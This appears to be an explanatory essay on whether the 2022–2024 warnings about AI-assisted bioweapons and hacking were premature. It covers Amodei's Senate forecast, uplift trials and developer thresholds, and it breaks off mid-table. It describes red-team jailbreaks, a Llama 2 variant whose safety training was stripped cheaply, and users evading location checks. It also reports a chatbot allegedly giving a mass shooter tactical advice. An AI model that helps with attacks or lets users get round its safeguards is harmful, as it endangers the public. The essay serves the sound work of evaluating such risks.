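# Were the AI misuse warnings of 2022 to 2024 premature or wrong?

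## What a misuse warning predicts, and what it means for one to be premature

An AI misuse warning is a forecast that people will use AI systems to do deliberate harm. Governments, AI companies and researchers issued many between 2022 and 2024, mostly about chatbots helping people make biological weapons and AI helping people break into computer systems. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", as Matsakis reported in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had given Congress a similar warning that July and said when the danger might arrive.

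As far as public reporting shows, nobody had attributed a mass-casualty biological or cyber attack to AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published that February, says that real AI-enabled bioattacks "haven't happened yet". In September, Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) still urged governments to build defences before such weapons become "demonstrably effective".

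In February 2026 an attacker shot and killed several people, including students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors have since sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the company knew of the suspect's plans and chose not to alert the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The attacker reportedly got tactical advice from the chatbot (Kitson, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, 2026). If that holds up in court, a chatbot did help with a mass killing, but the killer used a gun, so the case would not confirm the warnings about biological attacks and hacking.

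AI misuse is common in cyberattacks, although the predicted catastrophe has not happened. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* summarises the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some thirty countries, and reports that criminals and state-sponsored hackers already use general-purpose AI in their attacks.

One popular account is that the warnings came before the dangerous capabilities existed. This "not-yet" explanation may well be right, but it is also comforting to anyone whose forecast has just failed, so we should be precise about what it claims.

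### The parts of a warning

As an invented example, an official might have warned in January 2023: "Unless AI companies add safeguards, there is a one-in-five chance that by the end of 2025 chatbots will enable novices to make a dangerous virus, and that someone will kill thousands with one." A novice is someone without training in the relevant field, here laboratory biology.

The sentence makes a capability claim, which is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do or help people do. Here, the claim is that they will enable novices to make the virus. The sentence also makes a harm claim, that people will use this ability to cause damage. Its horizon, the period the prediction covers, runs to the end of 2025. The official gives a probability of one in five, on the condition that companies leave the safeguards out.

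Each of these can hold or fail independently of the others. If chatbots acquire the ability in 2025 but nobody uses it, because few people want to kill thousands of strangers, the capability claim is right and the harm claim is wrong. If a trained microbiologist who never needed a chatbot releases a virus in 2024 and kills thousands, the deaths don't support the capability claim, even if they remind everyone of the official's speech. If the ability appears in 2027, only the horizon was wrong. If companies add safeguards in 2024, the condition no longer holds, and the official has made no prediction about what happens next.

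Someone who gives an event a one-in-five chance expects it not to happen four times out of five, so its absence in 2025 is only weak evidence against the forecast. A series of forecasts provides stronger evidence. If the same official gives one-in-five odds to twenty unrelated events, about four should occur, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 per cent. When the event in a single warning doesn't happen, the stated probability mostly helps a reader judge how much to fault the speaker.

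Real warnings are seldom this complete. Harris's phrase includes a harm and a very large number but no time frame, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

### Uplift

Checking a capability claim about novices requires measuring uplift, the usual term for how much better people do a task with AI than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. The comparison includes the internet because early sceptics argued, as Transformer recounts, that chatbots could offer bad actors nothing that a search engine would not. If a chatbot only repeats publicly available information, its uplift is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming.

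*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) shows the basic design in a pilot that gave some people ChatGPT o1 plus the internet and others the internet only. Everyone attempted the same complex but common procedure at a real bench while the researchers watched. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result, a frequent problem with laboratory trials of this sort because they are slow and expensive.

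Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose 2 people in 100 finish a task with the internet and 8 in 100 finish it with AI. AI has quadrupled the success rate and raised it by 6 percentage points. Someone worried about a single determined attacker among millions of users will care about the quadrupling, while someone considering one particular would-be attacker will care that 92 people in 100 still fail.

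Whether the task takes place on a computer or in a lab also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) surveys past trials, including one in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. But they worked on a computer and didn't have to do lab work such as keeping a cell culture alive. When Anthropic released a new model in early 2026, it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", according to Transformer.

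AI also helps some users more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates four kinds of user. Lone actors mostly get information and troubleshooting, but are still limited by their lack of skill and equipment. Organised groups can pool skills and facilities, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders already have access to a laboratory and can get around identity checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards inside the AI model less useful against them. States already have so much capability that their relative gain may be small, but even a small gain could matter a great deal to a well-equipped weapons programme. A warning about novices can therefore prove wrong in the same year that a warning about trained staff comes true. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

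Uplift can also be zero or negative, despite its name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Transformer reports that in safety tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped experts up but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement.

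### Thresholds, and crossing one as a precaution

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic calls its stricter protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a High capability level for models that could meaningfully help someone cause severe harm.

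A bird flu alert illustrates the idea. In 2023 H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the US national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls advising him to wait. The team had already agreed that sustained spread from person to person would count as the start of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand let them take the alert seriously without panicking.

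Panjabi thinks AI lacks this discipline. Bill Gates announced in 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold of bio-attack capability. Panjabi agrees that it crossed a line, but complains that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen. Developers' own thresholds are better in this respect because reaching one triggers safeguards, but the developers also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide when a model has reached one.

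A model that a company places above a threshold often has not shown the dangerous ability. Under precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) quotes a passage from the International AI Safety Report for 2026 about companies that added protections to new models because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could help a novice with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's switch to ASL-3 in May 2025 was likewise "a precaution, not a confirmed capability" in the words of The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026), and OpenAI took a similar step the same year.

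Suppose a company sets its threshold at threefold uplift, and its trial gives an estimate of 2.5, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 5. The whole range would have to lie above 3 to show that the model is past the threshold, or below 3 to rule that out. Since neither is true, a careful company turns the protections on. A smaller, less precise trial would widen the range and make this kind of precautionary classification more likely, even if the model were the same. The classification therefore doesn't prove that a warning came true, but it does show that the developer could no longer confidently dismiss the warning.

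Some tests come out differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports its own trial, in which 527 teams played the attacker and experts graded their work without knowing which teams had used AI. Uplift was below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons, and biological weapons were the least concern. With a result like that, the developer's decision depends much less on caution.

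### Three explanations for the missing catastrophe

People usually give one of three explanations for the absence of the predicted attacks: the warnings were wrong about how attacks happen, the warnings were right about the danger but safeguards prevented the attacks, or AI did not yet have the necessary capability (the "not-yet" explanation).

Critics have argued since the warnings began that they misunderstood how attacks happen. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has talked at length with former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Matsakis that making a weapon takes several kinds of highly trained specialist, and that much of what they know comes from years of lab work and can't be conveyed in writing. Motive is scarce too. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year,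 yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If thousands of people have long had the knowledge and almost none have used it, giving it to more people may change less than the warnings assumed. But it may change a lot if most of the few who want to kill many people have so far lacked the knowledge. The historical record is too thin to settle this. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. With attacks so rare, three or four years without one are weak evidence for either side.

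Developers now stack several kinds of safeguards, in training, at release and in later monitoring, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. These safeguards do catch people. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking its chatbot Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. One was a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals, according to Panjabi, and the company banned the accounts. We can't know whether any of the five would have led to an attack, because a prevented catastrophe looks the same from outside as one that was never going to happen.

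Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, gives perhaps the clearest account of a capability that has only partly arrived. AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, and moderately skilled people can use them to alter existing viruses to infect humans or resist drugs. The tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and their users still need laboratory supplies. Panjabi similarly says that a model may write the protocol, but someone still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a room to grow the virus in.

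These explanations can all be true at once. Roughly, an AI-assisted attack within the horizon requires that the capability arrives, safeguards fail to contain it, and somebody then tries and succeeds. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of an attack is one in eight, and more doubt about any step lowers it. Different explanations can also apply at different times. A chatbot of 2023 may have been too weak to help, a chatbot of 2026 may be strong enough but guarded, and would-be killers may have preferred guns the whole time.

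Evidence can still partly distinguish these explanations. If researchers test a model with its safeguards removed and find large uplift, the explanation that AI is not yet capable enough no longer applies to that model. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, safeguards inside the model explain little, because anyone can download, run and modify its files, and so strip the safeguards out. If years then pass without the predicted misuse, the warning most likely misjudged the attackers.

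### Premature, wrong, or neither

A warning is premature if it was right about the capability but predicted it too early. It is wrong if the capability arrives and does not have the predicted effect. In the invented example, if the ability had appeared in 2027 and an attack had followed, the official's warning would have been premature by about two years. If the ability had appeared on time, with no safeguards, and a decade had passed without an attack, the official would have been wrong about the harm, though an official who gave odds of only one in five should be judged less harshly than one who was certain.

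Calling a warning premature or wrong depends on the capability having arrived. Until it does, calling the warning premature is a forecast that the capability will arrive, and that forecast needs evidence. A single warning can also be premature in one part and wrong in another, as when an official is early about what chatbots can do but mistaken about what people will do with them.

Some warnings were neither premature nor wrong. If the official had said in January 2023 that the ability would arrive in 2026, and it did, the capability claim would have been correct and on time. The absence of attacks in 2024 would not be evidence against it, because the official had not predicted any for that year. The warning would not be premature just because it was given years before the date it predicted.

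## The 2023 Senate testimony and other warnings that named a date

Few of the people who warned about AI misuse between 2022 and 2024 said when the danger would arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one who did. On 25 July 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI legislation that in two to three years AI might be able to supply all the hard-to-find knowledge that a biological attack requires. Three years have now passed, so readers can check his forecast.

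### The study and the extrapolation

Amodei based the forecast on six months of work that Anthropic had done with outside biosecurity specialists. He explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that some of the steps in causing biological harm take expert knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic and the specialists studied whether the AI systems of the day could supply that knowledge. He wrote that the systems could do so for some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

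Anthropic published a little more the next day, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company had spent more than 150 hours with the experts on red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find out how it can go wrong. The experts learned to jailbreak the model (get it to answer questions it should refuse) and worked on a private version without the monitoring that covers the public product. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at expert level, rarely in most areas of biology and more often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help bad actors do things they couldn't do with the internet alone, though it thought the effect was "likely small today".

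That is a conclusion about uplift, but nothing in the published account suggests that Anthropic had measured uplift with a comparison group. Anthropic listed testing models against a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. It also withheld the details as too sensitive, which is reasonable for biological weapons, but it meant that senators could not check which steps the model could fill in or how often it got them wrong.

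Amodei based his expectation of rapid change on a rough calculation. He told the senators that they could estimate an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He did not multiply these rates together, but doing so gives total growth of about 5.7 times a year at the slow end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times a year at the fast end (5 × 2 × 2). That comes to between 32 and 400 times over two years, and between roughly 180 and 8,000 times over three.

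These numbers are enormous, but they measure what developers put into a model, not how much it could help an attacker. A 400-fold increase in inputs doesn't show whether a model that fails at one difficult step will later succeed. To connect these inputs to what models could do in biology, Amodei relied on the finding that larger models did better and on his general observation that things AI couldn't do often became routine a couple of years later. His guess was sensible, but Anthropic didn't publish how many steps models of different sizes could complete, so outsiders couldn't see at what point models were projected to complete them all.

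### What the forecast committed him to

Amodei wrote that extrapolating from current systems to those of "2-3 years" later suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces", unless "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were in place by then. He added that this could greatly widen the range of people with the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack, but he didn't predict that anyone would carry one out.

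Counting from the day of the hearing, the window ran from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. Amodei gave a looser version late that afternoon, when Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses for recommendations. He said he would target "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" for biological risks, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). That window lasts until the end of December 2026, so in early December it still has a few weeks left. The difference between the two windows would matter only if somebody showed that a model first gained the ability in the second half of 2026.

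Anthropic's switch to ASL-3 in May 2025, two months before the window began, was only a precaution. Amodei's later remarks suggest a later arrival, if anything. In a 2026 post, reported by the Free Press Journal, he wrote that the newest models posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and that "biological risks may soon follow". Taken literally, this means he still thought the biological danger was in the future near the end of the period he had named for it. He may have meant attacks rather than abilities, though, in which case the remark is little evidence that his 2023 forecast was too early.

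His forecast is hard to judge, partly because he put no number on "substantial risk". Without one, nobody can say how much a miss should count against him.

The other is the condition about guardrails. If Amodei meant what members of the public can get out of a finished product, his forecast doesn't apply once a company installs good filters. If he meant what the underlying model can do, filters don't matter, and testers can check the claim by switching them off, much as Anthropic's experts did in 2023. His wording fits the first reading better, since the condition would otherwise be unnecessary. The second is more useful for judging him because it can be tested.

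Even on the first reading, one company's precautions couldn't meet the condition for everyone. Anthropic had already changed its training and added filters to its public model by the time of the hearing, but Amodei warned that bad actors might still build their own AI, steal a model or repurpose an open one.

### How the forecast changed in the retelling

The guardrails condition was the first part of the forecast to be lost, and Amodei himself left it out. In his spoken statement, the sentence about missing pieces ended with AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". In the written version, it ended only with more people having the technical capability. Later, answering a question from the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, he said that biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Most people would take "likely" to mean more than an even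 chance, which is a stronger claim than "a substantial risk". He roughly restored the condition in his closing remarks, saying that without restraints on AI systems "we're going to have a really bad time". People speak loosely over a two-hour hearing, but anyone who defends the forecast by quoting only the careful written text should admit that he also gave the stronger version under oath.

Blumenthal had changed Amodei's forecast further before any witness spoke. In his opening statement he told the panel that several of them had "put the timeline at 2 years" before the country would see the worst biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. He had attributed the forecast to several witnesses instead of one and dropped the three-year end of the range. He also described when the country would see the danger, while Amodei had written about what AI would be able to do. Later Blumenthal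 said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, although neither of the other two had committed to that.

Newspapers did much the same, to varying degrees. The Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's prediction that "malicious actors could use AI" to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. This wording makes the forecast about the attackers, and many readers would take the dates to mean when they would carry out their plots. The Washington Times (2023) opened with the claim that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". Further down, it gave the two-to-three-year claim quite accurately but left out the condition.

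Other reports were more cautious. Bartz's Reuters story, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), gave no number of years. It described a "medium-term" risk and reported that, according to Amodei, AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also gave no number of years and reported his warning that AI was "much closer than anticipated" to helping produce weapons of mass destruction. Fox News came closest to the written testimony, reporting that AI could be a few years from giving bad actors the capacity for biological attacks.

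A reader's verdict in 2026 depends a good deal on which version they remember. Suppose that by July 2026 some model with its safeguards off could supply every missing step, but nobody had used it in an attack. Amodei's written forecast would have come true, but a reader who remembered the IBJ version as a prediction of terrorist plots would call the forecast a failure. A reader who remembered Blumenthal's two years would have called it a failure from July 2025.

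The IBJ article also includes sceptics' objection that hyping AI's potential could help companies sell it. Amodei was the only one of the three witnesses who ran an AI company, and Google had put about $300 million into it. A commercial interest doesn't make a forecast false, and telling senators that a product may soon help terrorists is an unusual way to sell it. But the objection deserves some weight because Anthropic kept its evidence private, which left outsiders with little except the company's reputation to judge the warning by.

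### What Bengio and Russell said about timing

The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Both treated AI-assisted biological weapons as a problem that had already begun, so neither gave a future date for them.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave a range of years, but for AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. He thought it could take from "a few years to a couple of decades", or until roughly 2026 to 2043. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Bengio repeated the range and said that research is impossible to predict. He still asked for urgent action, because governments would probably need more than five years to prepare and such AI could arrive sooner. He called the deliberate use of AI as a weapon "already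 a possibility with present systems", and he expected current and coming AI to lower the barrier for non-experts in biology and computer hacking.

Russell was even more cautious about dates. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* he argued that AI as capable as people needed several more conceptual breakthroughs and that predicting when they would come was "very difficult". He reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would not be surprised by something like human-level AI within a decade, and that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, had said 5 to 20 years.

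Russell then gave an example of an expert who was wrongly confident that a technology would not arrive. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that people should prepare now, even if they turn out to have time to spare. That is good advice about preparation, but it doesn't include a forecast that anyone can check.

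Russell listed help with toxins and pathogens among the risks of current AI systems. He cited an exercise in which MIT students questioned chatbots about pandemic pathogens, and an older experiment with drug-discovery software. He wrote that systems that give guidance on such weapons should not stay on the market.

Of the three, only Amodei would have to call his warning premature to explain why nothing had happened by 2026. A claim that AI already helps people make weapons can't be premature in the same way, because it describes existing systems. Experiments on the systems of July 2023 could settle whether they gave meaningful help.

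### Warnings with and without dates

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the drug-discovery experiment in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that the organisers of an arms control conference had encouraged speakers to think about how others might misuse their work, so one speaker's company adapted its algorithms for predicting new medicines to look for nerve agents. The researchers used publicly available data. According to the passage Russell quotes, the model produced forty thousand molecules in less than six hours, which the researchers described as predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. The compounds it produced included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents.

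The team wrote that they had been "naïve" about misuse of their field, and the experiment is a fair reason to worry. But the toxicity figures are computer predictions, and a list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make the substance safely and then deliver it. The researchers had shown that existing software could do the design step, but they gave no date for anything further.

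Jason Matheny, who runs the American policy research organisation RAND, warned the Senate about AI twice in the spring of 2023. On 8 March he told one committee that the country was unprepared for the grave challenges AI posed, including novel cyber weapons and large-scale disinformation, according to RAND's summary the next day. His own short account of that testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), added that the expertise needed to assess these technologies is concentrated in the private sector. On 19 April he told another committee that what kept him up at night was people applying AI to new cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In July Amodei cited the March testimony as expressing similar concerns, but he added the timeframe himself.

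Anthropic returned to its forecast in October 2024 in *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, or by about April 2026. This was a deadline for lawmakers, and the company wrote that it didn't know exactly when the real dangers would arrive. But April 2026 falls inside Amodei's window, so presumably the rules were meant to be ready in time.

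It recalled warning "about a year ago" that frontier models (the most advanced ones) "might pose real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains within 2-3 years". The warning was actually fifteen months old, so a reader who counted from October 2023 would expect the window to close in October 2026 instead of July 2026. The reference to cyber is fair, since Amodei had listed cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology alongside biology. But "might pose real risks" is much easier to satisfy than a substantial risk of filling in all the missing pieces, and the recollection again left out the condition about guardrails.

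The evidence in the 2024 post does not fit the forecast well. The best AI score on the hardest section of GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, had risen from 38.8 to 77.3 per cent in under a year, close to the human expert score of 81.2 per cent. Yet Anthropic described the uplift over existing software and internet tools as "still relatively small", though growing rapidly, almost exactly as it had in July 2023. Perhaps exam questions don't test what a would-be weapon-maker lacks, or perhaps help with a long procedure stays small until a model can manage nearly all the steps. By the company's own account, the capability had not arrived when the post was published, nine months before the forecast window was due to begin.

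| Date | Speaker | Claim | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Urbina and colleagues | Drug-discovery software can propose molecules with higher predicted toxicity than known chemical weapons | None; they had already done it | None |
| 8 March 2023 | RAND's summary of Matheny | The US is unprepared for AI's security challenges, including novel cyber weapons | None | None |
| 19 April 2023 | Matheny | People may apply AI to cyber weapons and bioweapons that lack reliable defences | None | None |
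| 25 July 2023 | Amodei, in writing | AI will be able to fill in all the missing steps in causing biological harm | 2–3 years | No appropriate guardrails |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript | Biological risks will arrive | 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024 | Nothing in place to restrain AI systems |
| 25 July 2023 | Bengio | AI will match or beat people at most cognitive tasks; deliberate misuse is already possible | A few years to a couple of decades for the first part | None |
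| 25 July 2023 | Russell | Present AI systems can spread knowledge about making toxins and pathogens | None | None |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic | AI will help bad actors misuse biology beyond what the internet allows | 2–3 years, "rather than five or more" | No mitigation |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, recalling 2023 | Frontier models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks | 2–3 years from "about a year ago" | None |

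In the table, only Amodei and his company named future years for misuse. The UK's cyber agency also named dates in its January 2024 and May 2025 assessments, but only for hacking.

None of the speakers gave a numerical probability for misuse. Amodei used both "substantial risk" and "likely", and Bengio wrote of a "significant probability" that superhuman AI was a few years away. The only figure anyone gave at the hearing was Bengio's rough calculation that the right regulation might make a rogue AI, meaning one outside human control, about 100 times less probable. That is hard to use without a starting probability, because it could mean a fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and a legislator might reasonably spend very different sums on the two.

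## Warnings about chatbots already in use, and the experiments that tested them

Russell and Bengio told the Senate in July 2023 that existing AI systems could already help people misuse biology. Researchers could test that claim immediately by measuring uplift, the help a chatbot gives beyond what people can find on the internet. RAND and OpenAI each did so with 2023 models and published the results in January 2024. Until then, much of the public evidence came from two exercises run by researchers at MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, neither of which included a comparison group using only the internet.

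### The classroom and the hackathon

Russell had cited the earlier of the two exercises in his testimony. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described one hour of an MIT course in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that experts worry about and explained in outline how someone might obtain them. Two groups had to get around occasional refusals, and the third met none.

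The researchers concluded that once scientists had credibly identified viruses capable of causing a pandemic, chatbots would put them within reach of almost anyone, with or without laboratory skills. But they thought none of the four viruses was a likely cause of a deliberate pandemic, and they admitted that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing one. They attributed this mostly to gaps in public knowledge about viruses, and much less to the limits of the chatbots. They described the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, and said they published because the results worried them.

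In October 2023 an overlapping team tested open-weight models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). Seventeen hackathon participants played bioterrorists who were open about their intentions. They spent one to three hours asking two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model, about a historical pandemic flu virus. The ordinary version almost always refused to answer, while a "Spicy" version, whose safety training had been removed for about $200, nearly always tried to. No participant obtained everything needed to get the virus, though one came very close.

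This hackathon did compare two models, one that refuses and one that doesn't. The results show that safety training keeps a model from revealing a good deal and that anyone with the model's files can cheaply undo that training. The comparison can't establish whether a search engine would have served the participants as well. People in both exercises could also search the web while they used the chatbots, so they may have found some of their information without AI's help.

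Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that they were not claiming that chatbots provide information people can't get elsewhere, only that chatbots make it much easier to find and understand. That is plausible, but it is still a claim about uplift. If chatbots save effort, people who have one should get further in three hours than people who don't, and the experiment had no group without chatbots for comparison.

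They wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which releasing them freely does more harm than good, but added, "Future models will." One of the best-known papers on the dangers of open models was therefore a warning about future models, and it gave no date for when they would cross that threshold.

In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, checked the biology citations in a policy paper that recommended keeping some very capable future models closed. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn found that the evidence consisted only of Anthropic's statements, which relied on data that no outsider could see, and a single "experiment" without a control group. In the comments, a SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, and added that there was some confusion, "including among the authors", about whether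 the SecureBio papers were meant to show this.

Another commenter objected that nobody serious was claiming that current systems were dangerous enough. 1a3orn's answer seems only partly right to me, but the part that seems right is important. The policy paper made factual claims about models at some unspecified point in the future, but recommended things to do soon or now.

 

### RAND's twelve teams

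RAND ran its study in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared twelve teams of three researchers, each team playing a group planning a biological attack. The four fictional scenarios had attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two other teams each also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

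Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), once for biology and once for operations. RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, which penalises lopsided plans. A plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2, while an ordinary average would give it 3.

The eight teams with chatbots averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the 3.52 averaged by the four internet-only teams. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored 0.56 below, but neither gap was statistically significant. No plan reached 7, the score the experts required to call it satisfactory.

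Three extra teams showed how much a plan's score depended on the people behind it. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last of all fifteen. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and scored highest, at 5.24. However, fewer experts judged its plan, and the plan did not go through the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's chat logs also suggested that it succeeded by reading academic papers carefully, and that jailbreaking contributed little.

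### What refusals did to the result

RAND tested two chatbots with their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web, and one team said it was hard to use "even as a research assistant". The other answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, coax it past its guardrails and collect its output in small pieces. The team that most praised this chatbot for providing the information it needed produced the worst of the twelve plans. This is also a reason for caution about the participants' reports from the hackathon, where all but one said the Spicy model was much more helpful.

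A chatbot can fail to help because it doesn't know the answer or because it refuses to give it, and RAND's scores don't distinguish between the two. The distinction hardly matters to an official who wants to know whether the products on sale in 2023 were dangerous, since real users met the same refusals. It matters a great deal for the not-yet explanation, which is about what the models could do. Mouton and colleagues noted that they had not examined models without guardrails, and that future versions might be both more capable and less restricted.

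### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. The students given GPT-4 used the standard model, while the 25 experts given it used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Those experts worked in a monitored room without their phones.

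Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, and most finished in about three hours. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and the marking scheme, and its graders did not know who had used GPT-4. They marked each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the work.

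Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. GPT-4 didn't save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI called the gains "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

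That last statement was disputed. Enough comparisons will produce a few that look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent cut-off by the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the cut-off to 0.1 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and applied no correction.

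Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that it suits researchers fishing through many unrelated comparisons, but that this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He has a good case on that point, but his other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared the odds to getting five tails in five coin flips, or 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on all five.

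He also noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 on one task, against 1 of 25 without it, and read this as a fourfold improvement. That ratio depends on five people. If GPT-4 made no difference and those five would have succeeded either way, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time.

A version of GPT-4 that rarely refused requests most likely helped trained biologists a little. The students gained less, and the warnings were mostly about people without training. This is weak evidence that AI helps experts more than beginners, because only the experts had that version. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1 per cent of the experts'. The students were also poor stand-ins for novices, because OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected.

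| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | 9–12 non-scientists | Nothing | Occasional | Chatbots gave guidance that worried the researchers |
| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | 17, from non-experts to biology graduate students | Ordinary and uncensored Llama 2 | Almost always from the first, rarely from the second | Nobody got all the information; one came close |
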